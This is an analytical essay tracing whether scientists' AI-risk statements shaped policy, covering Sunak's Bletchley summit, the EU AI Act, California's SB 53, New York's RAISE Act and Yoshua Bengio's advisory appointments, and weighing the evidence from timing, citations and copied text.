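Reporters knew about the summit plan before the official announcement. An undated link post, *Rishi to outline his vision for Britain to take the world lead*, summarises an article on Sunak's wish to host an international summit and launch a global AI watchdog. It notes that Altman, who had been promoting such a watchdog, "met Mr Sunak last week". If that refers to the meeting on 24 May, the article appeared in the week of the statement, and the plan was firm enough to reach the press no more than a few days after the statement.

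On 5 June Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the taskforce, gave a television interview that The Irish Times reported under the headline *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). The UK government formally announced the summit two days later in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. Officials mentioned the extinction statement in one sentence near the top, writing that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. They gave more space to the G7, the meeting with the company heads and Britain's AI industry, and wrote that the summit would build on discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The release also included approving quotations from Hassabis and Amodei, who had both signed the statement.

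The release's sentence about the experts is weak evidence that their warning led to the summit. It shows that whoever drafted the release found the warning useful in presenting the summit, but a press officer would have wanted to mention it whether the summit had been under discussion for two days or two months.

### Who wanted a summit, and when

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the most detailed account of the Downing Street meeting, relying partly on two unnamed people with knowledge of it. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He invited them to the summit Britain was planning and got each to agree to let the government test their company's models before release.

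If this is right, Sunak was planning the summit before the statement came out, so the claim that its publication caused the summit fails the hoop test. But in the same account, Sunak asks the three men why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That declaration is clearly the extinction statement, which did not come out until six days later.

Either Sunak had seen the statement early, or the sources have merged two conversations. The first is possible because the Center for AI Safety had to collect and confirm signatures before publication, so the text was probably circulating by 24 May, and three of its signatories were at the meeting. In that case, 30 May is the wrong date for the test, because Sunak could have read the statement before he decided on a summit. The sources may also have misremembered, since the article appeared almost twenty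 months after the meeting. The reference to a summit "that November" also looks like hindsight, because the government was still saying only "this autumn" on 7 June. Using the account to show that the summit came first requires a reason to trust the sources about the invitation but not about the declaration.

Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives at the summit, gave members of parliament a different account a week after it. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he placed the prime minister's decision "in the summer". This doesn't show whether the decision came before or after the extinction statement, because he used the same phrase for events in early June. He explained the decision by saying that companies would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, and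 that nobody, including their makers, could predict what these models would be able to do. He didn't mention the extinction statement in this answer, but the committee's chair had asked him how he defined safety, so he had little reason to.

Clifford had his own interests, since he ran an investment firm that backs technology start-ups and was describing a decision by the man who had appointed him. According to TIME, he was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI companies and had helped to design the taskforce that spring. He was therefore well placed to know whether advisers and company heads persuaded Sunak in private, which is one of the rival explanations. They could have made the argument Clifford gave the committee without any public statement. Still, it would be odd for him to invent it, and it fits the readout of 24 May.

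In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said he had called the summit because leaders had a responsibility to address the "new fears and new dangers" that come with new technology. A politician in his position would present the event as his own foresight, whoever had suggested it. It remains unclear who first proposed it to him.

The extinction statement doesn't ask for a summit, so the idea for one didn't come from its text. If a scientists' letter supplied the idea, the pause letter is the more likely source, because it had already prompted the twelve European parliamentarians to call for a summit.

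Rishi Sunak also had reasons to hold a summit that had little to do with scientists. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* describes the summit as the first part of a three-part "grand plan" for his first official visit to Washington as prime minister, and notes that Brexit had left Britain outside the Trade and Technology Council, where American and European officials met. Those officials had discussed AI rules in Sweden the month before without Britain, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Sunak to pitch leading AI role for UK*. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* adds that the effort he put in suggested a prime minister "with one eye on his legacy". These motives explain why he would want to host a summit, but not why he chose AI safety as its subject or why it came to concentrate on the most extreme risks.

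### How the focus narrowed

The government described both the taskforce and the summit differently as the year went on:

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Official wording |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Taskforce | "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models" |
| 7 June | Summit | "the risks of AI, including frontier systems" |
| June | Taskforce, on the appointment of its chair | "our leadership in AI safety and development" |
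| August | Summit | "safety at the frontier of AI technology" |
| 2 November | Summit | "next steps for the safe development of frontier AI" |

The June wording on the taskforce comes from the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the August wording from its *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, and the last from its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models.

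The timing is better evidence for the extinction statement's influence here than it was for the summit's existence, because most of the narrowing happened after 30 May. But the narrowing had other possible causes. Hogarth, the taskforce's new chair, had published his own warning about a race to "God-like AI" in April, so the taskforce might have turned towards safety under him anyway. And if TIME's sources are right about the testing agreement, that turn had begun by 24 May.

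The best evidence that the statement had an effect is Sunak's later use of its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Officials didn't report any such comparison in their readout of 24 May. On 7 June, Sunak appeared to accept the comparison but said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). The following week, he answered a question about existential risk by saying that some people put the danger "alongside things like pandemics or nuclear war", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. In October, a week before the summit, he quoted the whole statement in a speech published by the UK government as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). This wording would be hard to explain if the statement had played no part, so it comes close to a smoking gun for the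 claim that the statement changed how Sunak described the risk.

It is weaker evidence of what Rishi Sunak believed. In the same October speech he told people not to lose sleep over extinction and said that some experts thought it would never happen. He said he was acting anyway because "so many of the biggest developers of this technology" were themselves warning of the risk. He singled out the developers rather than the scientists who had signed alongside them, so a letter from professors alone might have had less effect on him.

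Meanwhile, British diplomats were trying to get the extreme risks into the summit's agreed text. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October that Sunak wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". That term is milder than "extinction" and also covers a large terrorist attack or the collapse of a power grid.

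Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration. Clifford told the committee that it contained the first shared account of what frontier AI is. He said it covered catastrophic risks, such as AI helping a terrorist to build a biological weapon, as well as harms to society. The encyclopedia article *AI Safety Summit 2023* quotes the declaration's two main lines of work as "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and "building respective risk-based policies". This wording leaves each government free to decide what to do, and Clifford confirmed that the declaration created no formal obligations. The same governments commissioned a report on the science, chaired by Bengio.

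According to Clifford, the summit was also broader than its critics suggested. He said its opening sessions included a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. He was defending the summit against the charge that it had ignored such problems, but the demonstration is a specific detail that others in the room could have contradicted.

### How easily the same order could arise by chance

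Even without knowing anything about British politics, one can ask how surprising it is for a policy to follow a scientists' statement. Suppose that organisers release *k* statements on random days over a period of *T* days, and that an observer is impressed whenever a government acts within *w* days of one. For any given day, the chance that one particular statement came out in the preceding *w* days is about *w*/*T*. The chance that it did not is 1 − *w*/*T*, and the chance that none of them did is that number multiplied by itself *k* times. The share of days that follow at least one statement is therefore about

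1 − (1 − *w*/*T*)^*k*

The main statements from the pause letter to the Pro-Human AI Declaration number ten, if each of the four IDAIS meetings counts separately. Taking 1,350 days as the period, which is roughly the time from early 2023 to autumn 2026, gives these results:

| Days allowed after each statement | Share of all days that qualify |
|---|---|
| 8 (from the extinction statement to the summit announcement) | 6% |
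| 30 | 20% |
| 90 | 50% |
| 155 (from the extinction statement to the opening at Bletchley) | 70% |

If a government chose its announcement dates at random, half of its AI policies would therefore come within three months of a scientists' statement. Out of twenty such policies, about four would come within a month of one. Someone who listed only those four would seem to have found a pattern.

The assumption of random dates is wrong. When statements bunch together, their windows overlap and cover fewer days. But policies bunch too, often at the same times, because a new model or a summit prompts both scientists and governments to act. This makes coincidences more common than the formula suggests.

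Organisers also choose their dates, so an expected policy event can help to explain when a statement appears. The red lines campaigners presumably launched at the UN General Assembly because diplomats and journalists were already there. The government announced the Bletchley summit in June, and the "Managing AI Risks" paper first circulated shortly before the summit began. Anyone applying a 30-day window would credit the paper with the declaration of 1 November. The paper might have affected some late wording, but it can't be the reason that 28 countries were meeting. There is no sign that the Center for AI Safety timed the extinction statement for Sunak's trip to Washington.

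The eight-day gap looks more impressive, because only 6 per cent of days fall so soon after a statement, but its weight as evidence depends on how likely an announcement by 7 June was without the statement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance was 0.8 if the statement contributed to the summit. If the government otherwise picked its dates at random, the chance without the statement would be 0.06. The likelihood ratio would then be 13, which would raise a prior probability of 25 per cent that the statement contributed to 82 per cent. But the government had a White House visit scheduled, the prime minister wanted to show leadership on AI, and a readout claimed an international role for Britain. If those facts made an announcement by 7 June 60 per cent likely without the statement, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the probability rises only to 31 per cent.

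A very short gap between the statement and the summit announcement makes coincidence less likely. But it also weakens the case that the statement led to the summit, because it leaves less time for officials to read the statement, agree on a summit, win the prime minister's support and collect quotations from the companies. Governments can move that fast, though it is easier when they already have a plan.

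### What the statement changed in Britain

The statement probably did not put extreme AI risk on Sunak's agenda, since his officials recorded a discussion of existential threats on 24 May. If he had already seen the text by then, however, it could have prompted that discussion. The statement may well have made the subject a higher priority, because a prime minister who has publicly promised to look carefully at something has to be seen doing so.

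There is a strong case that the extinction statement affected the *framing* of AI risk. Within days, Sunak began publicly comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, and he was still doing so in October. However, this evidence covers only one leader's words, and he made the comparison quite cautiously.

Little of the content of British policy can be credited to the statement. The main measures have other visible sources. Altman had been promoting a global watchdog, and the testing agreement apparently came out of the meeting with the company heads. If the statement did influence content, it was most likely through the summit's growing emphasis on catastrophic risk. Successive drafts of the summit's agenda, with officials' comments, would show whether anyone used the statement to argue for that emphasis.

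The claim that the statement affected the timing of the summit announcement is unproven and rather doubtful, although the short gap between the two made it attractive. The visit to Washington explains the announcement's date well enough. An internal plan from mid-May that set a later date for the announcement, or included no summit, would be a good reason to reconsider.

As for *adoption*, a prime minister can call a conference without a vote, and no account describes the statement winning over an opponent in government. 28 countries did have to agree to the declaration, but nothing public shows that the statement changed any of their positions. British law is the clearest negative result. In March the government had proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. In October, while Sunak was quoting the extinction statement, Quartz's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* reported his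 view that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

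## What does a citation in a law or official document show?

Sunak's case shows that a politician can cite scientists prominently, and even sincerely, without changing the law. In other cases, a citation is the only public evidence of advice that officials followed closely. Telling these cases apart requires checking where the citation appears, when it was added and whether the surrounding text changed.

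In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), the American sociologist Carol Weiss described seven ways governments use research, which later writers usually reduce to three. In *instrumental use*, officials act on a finding or recommendation. In *conceptual use*, research changes how they understand a problem without settling any one decision. In *symbolic use*, they cite research to justify a decision they have already made for other reasons.

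If research was used instrumentally, a provision should have changed after the research arrived, ideally with a note connecting the two. Conceptual use leaves new vocabulary, often without a citation, because people who absorb an idea tend to forget where they got it. Symbolic use leaves citations in speeches, preambles and press releases, but the binding text doesn't change. Weiss also described a tactical use, in which an agency under pressure to act announces that it is studying the matter. The announcement gives the agency more time, so the findings hardly matter.

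The categories overlap in practice. A minister can follow a recommendation because it is sound and then advertise its authors because they are famous.

### Two European citations

In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament replied to the pause letter. They were well placed to act on it because they were working on the AI Act, and two of them were its lead negotiators. They did not endorse the letter's more alarming claims, but they agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention and promised rules for it.

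The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no duties for the makers of foundation models, but the version Parliament adopted in June 2023 did. EU governments had already written general-purpose AI into their own negotiating position in December 2022, and Parliament's lead negotiators were circulating draft obligations in mid-March 2023, about a week before the date on the pause letter. So the letter can't have supplied the idea, but it might have made the obligations stricter or easier to agree on. Drafts from between mid-March and the committee vote in May might show whether it did.

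Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission President, quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. She then asked legislators to adopt the AI Act quickly, proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, and offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers. None of these measures depends on a risk of extinction. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier, and giving start-ups supercomputer time is industrial policy. The panel is the most likely case of instrumental use, but the one-sentence statement doesn't include that proposal.

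The AI Act also changed after the speech. Legislators added stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and in a recital (an explanatory paragraph that creates no duties itself) they listed problems of control and self-replicating models among the dangers. They attributed the list to "international approaches", and parts of it match, almost word for word, a code of conduct that the G7 governments published in October 2023. The list seems to reflect the scientists' worry, but crediting the extinction statement would require showing how that worry got into the G7's text.

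### California's experts and the law that names them

Scientists' involvement is much better documented in California. In 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Hinton and Bengio publicly backed it, and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund co-sponsored it. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

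Newsom's objection was about evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that July, quotes his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. One of its three leaders was Li Fei-Fei, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued against SB 1047.

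The working group published its final report in June 2025, and a law followed in September. Before then, a sceptic could reasonably have called the group a tactical use of research, because a governor who has just vetoed a popular safety bill has an obvious reason to say that experts are looking into it.

That law is Wiener's second bill, SB 53. Its legislative findings (the opening list of reasons for a law) refer to the group's work twice in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In finding (c), legislators say the group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". In finding (o), they cite its report and testimony from hearings as reflecting advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risk.

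The claim that the report shaped the law passes the obvious hoop test, which is that the report must have come before the provisions it influenced. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report came out, but it was then a narrower bill about a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. After the group had finished, he added the requirements that AI companies publish safety plans and report incidents. Committee staff wrote in July that the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations of the Working Group Report", and listed six amendments that drew on the report.

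Wiener had strategic reasons to cite the group whatever he thought of its work. Newsom had vetoed his previous bill for lacking an empirical basis, and a new bill with the approval of Newsom's own experts would be awkward to veto. So finding (c) would be useful to Wiener even if he had written the whole bill before reading the report.

What happened to the six amendments is more informative than the compliment. Four survived in some form:

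- Companies must describe the thresholds at which they consider a model's capabilities dangerous.
- The fullest duties apply only to companies above a certain revenue.
- Companies must report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours.
- The state must publish yearly anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports.

Two proposals were dropped. One would have made companies disclose whether they could shut a model down, and the other would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists dropping the audits among the concessions made "to address opposition concerns".

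So officials used the report to shape the law's provisions, except where industry objected strongly enough. Legislators dropped the audits but kept the praise in finding (c). The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing as key instruments of transparency. Legislators repeated that sentence in finding (h) but left out third-party evaluations.

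### Which scientists are in the text?

The working group was a panel of experts, but it did not write any of the consensus statements. To connect those statements with SB 53, one also has to find out whose work the group used.

In finding (j) of SB 53, legislators describe the dangers of advanced AI as including "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". In July, Wiener had quoted nearly the same words from the working group's report. They match an earlier passage in the Bengio-led International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which warned of "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and society losing control over general-purpose AI". Most people would write "cyberattacks" instead of "AI-enabled hacking", as legislators do in SB 53's definitions. The less common wording and the identical order make coincidence unlikely.

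A California statute uses a phrase from a scientists' report without crediting the scientists. The phrase appears only in a finding, and findings do not oblige anyone to do anything. The statute's binding definition of catastrophic risk covers similar dangers in different words.

Committee staff also used the International AI Safety Report to answer an objection. They opened their July analysis by describing the complaint that the evidence on AI risk was too thin to justify regulation, which was close to Newsom's reason for the veto. They then quoted a passage from the report on the danger of waiting for stronger proof. This is conceptual use, or at least an attempt at it, because the staff were trying to change what legislators thought a lack of evidence implied.

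The extinction statement appears once in the September analysis, in a discussion of loss of control. Staff wrote that this was one of the concerns that had led several hundred experts to sign, although the statement doesn't mention loss of control. The citation could not have affected the wording of the bill, because legislators had last amended it on 5 September and the hearing was on the 11th. There were also few votes to win, because the Senate had passed the bill by 37 votes to none and the committee had passed an earlier version by 10 to none.

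Another text by scientists may have influenced SB 53 more directly. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Li and 15 other researchers published "A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy". They argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They asked for a taxonomy of risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a taxonomy of possible policies and a blueprint matching those policies to circumstances. They also favoured incident reporting and wanted policymakers to look into transparency requirements.

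The personal connection is strong, since Li helped lead the working group and Bommasani was a lead writer of its report. The general approach is also similar. SB 53 requires companies to publish what they do about catastrophic risk but leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

The evidence is weaker for particular provisions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which opposes the article, calls the four requests "unworkably vague" and says existing work arguably already meets them. If the requests are that vague, a researcher can't easily show that legislators adopted them. SB 53 does exempt risks from information that is already public, which resembles the idea of measuring what AI adds to existing dangers. But the committee lists that exemption among the changes it made to satisfy the bill's opponents, so lobbying explains it at least as well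 as the article does.

Casper and colleagues proposed instead that governments begin with rules that bring evidence about AI risks into the open, and they suggested 15 goals for such rules. SB 53 fits this proposal quite well too. Two groups of researchers who disagreed about how much evidence regulation needs could each claim the law as their idea, and its content doesn't show which claim is right.

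They also reported that five of the 17 people who wrote "A Path", including Li, had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 says that several authors have unlisted affiliations, without naming them. These ties don't make their advice wrong, but officials who cite "experts" may partly be citing an industry's view, and a tally of scientists' influence would count that view as science.

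A citation can't settle whether my reading of SB 53's origins is right, so it helps to compare the law with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

### Did the failed bill help to produce the later law?

| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 with the committee's July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | In place before training starts | Published | Published, as a "frontier AI framework" |
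| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer explains why it released them | Developer publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut models down | Developer discloses whether it can | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Required | Yearly from 2030 | No requirement |
| Size test, besides computing power | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |
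| Oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | Incident reports to the Attorney General | Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services |

SB 53 clearly resembles SB 1047. Wiener introduced both bills, both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of SB 53's requirements are milder versions of provisions in SB 1047.

Supporters of SB 1047 can therefore argue that it eventually succeeded. Without the bill there would have been no veto, without the veto no working group, and without the working group no SB 53 in its present form. The documents support each step. Wiener described the working group as part of Newsom's veto, and committee staff described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. By Lewis's definition, SB 1047 was very probably a cause of SB 53.

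Legislators might still have passed a transparency law without ever debating SB 1047. They note in finding (l) that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic supported SB 53. If legislators wanted some AI safety law in 2025, they could have required developers to publish such frameworks. The law would probably have taken longer to pass, and the bill might have had a less determined author.

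Crediting the scientists also requires showing that their support made the difference to the bill's passage, and this is the weakest step. Hinton and Bengio endorsed a bill that Wiener had already introduced, so their endorsement can't explain why it existed, though it might have helped the bill through the legislature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance that their support made the difference, a 90 per cent chance that the bill's passage led to the working group, and an 80 per cent chance that the group was necessary for SB 53 in its present form. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps held, the chance that all three held is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 22 per cent. However strong the evidence for the later steps, the total can't exceed the 30 per cent for the first.

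The Center for AI Safety has a better claim to have influenced policy than the individual signatories do, but that claim rests on its lobbying for the bill, not on the extinction statement.

### New York copies the findings and drops the experts

State senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. They often cited scientists, but mostly in press releases.

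In May 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. In *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, Gounardes (2025) joined Bores in accusing them of disregarding "repeated warnings from scientists, engineers, and international bodies". The release links to the University of Oxford's notice of the "Managing AI Risks" paper in *Science* and to an essay by Anthropic. It doesn't name the paper or its authors, so a text search for "Bengio" would miss the connection. Gounardes and Bores were defending their right to legislate, and they did not trace any clause of their own bill to the paper.

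In August 2025, Gounardes and Bores again cited scientists in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025). They invoked "the literal godfathers of AI" and quoted the International AI Safety Report and the California working group's report, which they identified only as "one recent report" with a link. Both houses had already passed the bill, and the sponsors were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. These citations came too late to shape the text the legislature passed, though they might have affected Hochul's decision.

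When Hochul signed the bill in December, the sponsors reused the same two quotations in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The two releases together contain four citations, but the repeats add almost no evidence.

In January 2026 Gounardes introduced S8828, which repealed and replaced the act's main article. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the original bill or substitute California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

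The legislative findings in the bill, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), are very nearly California's. SB 53 has 16 findings and S8828 has ten, and every one of the ten has a Californian counterpart, in the same order. A 30-word sentence about public trust is identical in both. Elsewhere the drafters changed a few words:

| Subject | SB 53 (California) | S8828 (New York) |
|---|---|---|
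| Benefits of AI | "wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science" | "wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate modeling" |
| What policymakers can do | "align incentives to simultaneously protect consumers" | "simultaneously protect consumers" |
| Incident reporting systems | "enable monitoring" | "facilitate understanding and monitoring" |
| Catastrophic risks | "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", with three examples | No causes or examples |
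| What reports let the government do | "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" | "monitor effectively" |
| Limits of transparency | "but collective safety will depend" | "and collective safety will depend" |

Political scientists use such overlaps, which they call *text reuse*, to study how policies spread between governments. Two legislatures could independently decide to require incident reports, but they would not independently write the same 30-word sentence. Overlap alone doesn't show who copied whom, since both could have used a lobbyist's model bill. The dates show that California's text came before New York's. The mention of wildfires suggests that the wording also began in California, where wildfire forecasting is a more natural first example of AI's benefits than it is in New York.

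New York's drafters left out six findings, including both that refer to the working group. Presumably they saw no reason to praise a panel appointed by another state's governor. They also dropped the finding on whistleblowers, presumably because the legislature had already removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act. They deleted the three examples of catastrophic risk too, which removed the phrase that seems to come from the International AI Safety Report.

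S8828's findings don't mention scientists, though the bill is derived from a law that experts demonstrably helped to shape. Someone counting citations would conclude that experts influenced California's law but not New York's, even though the two laws impose very similar duties.

New York's law adds little independent evidence of the scientists' influence because it copies from California's. New York did make some choices of its own. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee the companies. But the penalties moved closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the maximum for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

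Experts recommended independent audits. New York's RAISE Act required them when introduced, and California's SB 53 did for part of the summer, but MultiState notes that neither final law requires them.

### Counting citations by the thousand

Following single documents like this is slow, and the choice of documents can bias the result. Some researchers count citations in bulk instead.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the comments that people and organisations send to US federal agencies about AI. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. They discarded duplicates, mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations and sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

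A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained nearly ten. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The researchers found little support in the comments for the worry that companies might overwhelm regulators with technical material. They point out that companies have other ways to reach officials, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

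The study measures what evidence regulators receive, and its authors say they don't know what effect that evidence has. Many of the requests never led to a rule, so there was often no outcome to compare with the comments. The authors also did not examine why commenters cited a source, so a citation to the "Managing AI Risks" paper would count the same whether the commenter was relying on it or attacking it.

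Alexander Love studied how agencies cited public comments in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, roughly two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record that would stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

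An agency can change its text for another reason and then cite a comment that happens to support the change, so the remaining third is not a rate of influence either. If half of the changes in that third would have happened anyway (an invented figure), a citation would reflect influence about one time in six.

Love's figure doesn't apply directly to California. Federal agencies have a legal duty to consider comments, which gives them a reason to cite those comments, while California's legislators didn't have to mention the working group. Still, the figure is a good reason not to assume that officials cite what persuaded them.

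Other work the paper reviews suggests that people choose sources to suit their politics. In a study of congressional committees and think tanks, only 5 per cent of the scientific papers they cited were cited by both the Republican and the Democratic side. One would expect more overlap if officials were mostly following the evidence.

### What the counts miss and what they inflate

Citation counts miss any influence that officials don't write down, and Weiss's work suggests there is a lot of it. An official might hear Bengio speak, start worrying about loss of control and ask a colleague to draft something, but never cite him. A low count is therefore weak evidence that scientists had no effect.

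Counts also miss research that reaches a law through another document. SB 53's findings cite the working group but not the International AI Safety Report, from which the group's report appears to have borrowed. Counts can also miss citations to a different version of the same paper. Preprints, which researchers circulate before peer review, made up 42 per cent of the research citations in the federal comments. A search for the published version of the "Managing AI Risks" paper would miss everyone who cited the preprint.

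The same chains can inflate a count of citations. Gounardes and Bores quoted both the International AI Safety Report and the California report, but the two were not independent expert sources, because the California report had drawn on the international one. Self-citation can also inflate the count, since an institute that cites its own open letter in every submission can make the letter look widely used. In the federal comments, 38 commenters, or 5 per cent of the total, made 55 per cent of all self-citations.

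Citations can also be wrong. When Tran and colleagues tested their software, roughly a fifth of the citations it extracted were errors. People make mistakes too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis of SB 53 cites the extinction statement in footnote 32. Footnote 33, on the dangers of relying on a few AI models, reads "Id. at pp. 123-126". In legal writing, "id." means the work cited immediately before. But the extinction statement is one sentence long, so the staff presumably meant the International AI Safety Report, which they cite in at least eight other footnotes. Software that followed the convention would credit the passage to the extinction statement.

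## What does it show when signatories become official advisers?

Scientists who work inside government can influence policy without anyone citing them. Yoshua Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023 and the extinction statement in May. By September he was advising the British government on AI, and he has since held official posts in Brussels and at the United Nations.

| Date | Post | Who chose him | Reasons given |
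|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Advisory board of Britain's AI taskforce | The taskforce | Expertise in AI research |
| 2 November 2023 | Chair of the "State of the Science" report, later the International AI Safety Report | UK government, with the support of the countries at Bletchley | Most-cited computer scientist, founder of the Mila institute, adviser to Britain and the UN |
| 30 September 2024 | Chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | European AI Office | Expertise, ability and independence (the criteria for every chair) |
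| 3 March 2026 | Co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI | The panel's 40 members | None given |

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced the first of these posts in a progress report. The UK government gave its reasons for the November appointment in a press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Officials called Bengio "uniquely placed" to lead the work and didn't mention either statement. This omission is only weak evidence that the signatures didn't matter, because a government looking for a neutral chair would be unlikely to advertise that he had signed petitions on the subject.

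One reason officials gave for appointing Bengio was that he already advised the UK government, which he had been doing for about two months. One appointment helps to justify the next, so his four posts do not reflect four independent judgements of his merits.

### Three explanations for one appointment

The statements may have led to Bengio's appointments by making him, a scientist known for technical work, a public voice on AI risk. Or his standing may explain both the signatures and the appointments, since the organisers of an open letter and a government looking for a chair both want a Turing Award winner. Officials who already worried about extreme risks may also have chosen a scientist who shared their view. Ian Hogarth, for example, had published his warning about "God-like AI" before he chaired the taskforce that put Bengio on its board.

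All three explanations predict that scientists would sign a warning and then get an official post, so the dates can't show which is right. A shortlist of candidates might help. If officials had considered equally eminent scientists who hadn't signed, their notes on why they passed them over would come close to proving one of the explanations. No such shortlist is public. The obvious comparison is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and openly dismissed fears of extinction. But LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist, which would probably have ruled him out as an independent chair whatever his views.

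Advisory posts that signatories held before the statements are more helpful evidence. Canada's government made Bengio co-chair of its Advisory Council on AI in 2019, four years before the statements, so his standing was already enough to get him a post of this kind. His standing alone may not have got him the later British post, which concerned the risks of the most advanced models.

A strong selection effect should also have kept critics out, but the British government did not exclude them. It thanked eight expert reviewers in *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the summit. They included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, but also Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had publicly criticised the pause letter. Reviewing a draft is a much smaller job than chairing a report, though, so officials could have welcomed critics as reviewers and still wanted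 a like-minded chair.

Bengio also kept his post after the government that chose him lost power. Labour replaced Rishi Sunak's government in July 2024, and the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) confirmed that he would stay on as chair for 2025. This counts a little against the idea that he owed the post to officials who shared his views, but replacing a chair halfway through a project is awkward, and the new ministers may have left him in place for that reason.

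On this evidence, Bengio's standing made him eligible, and his known concern about AI risk probably helped. The evidence that his signatures helped is weak. If he had been just as worried but hadn't signed, he would still have given interviews and talked to ministers, and officials looking for an eminent scientist who took the risks seriously would still have found him.

### What the chair controls

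The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set narrow terms for the report. Bengio was to summarise existing research on frontier AI and identify priorities for further research, and the report would "not make policy or regulatory recommendations". Britain chose the chair, although the other countries at Bletchley agreed to support the work. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, Bengio said he was honoured that the UK government had appointed him.

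Within those terms, he has a great deal of power. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules. The chair decides the scope of the report, picks the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on its wording. Governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and must meet at least twice for each report. A secretariat, hosted by the UK AI Safety Institute for the first edition, handles administration and collates the comments.

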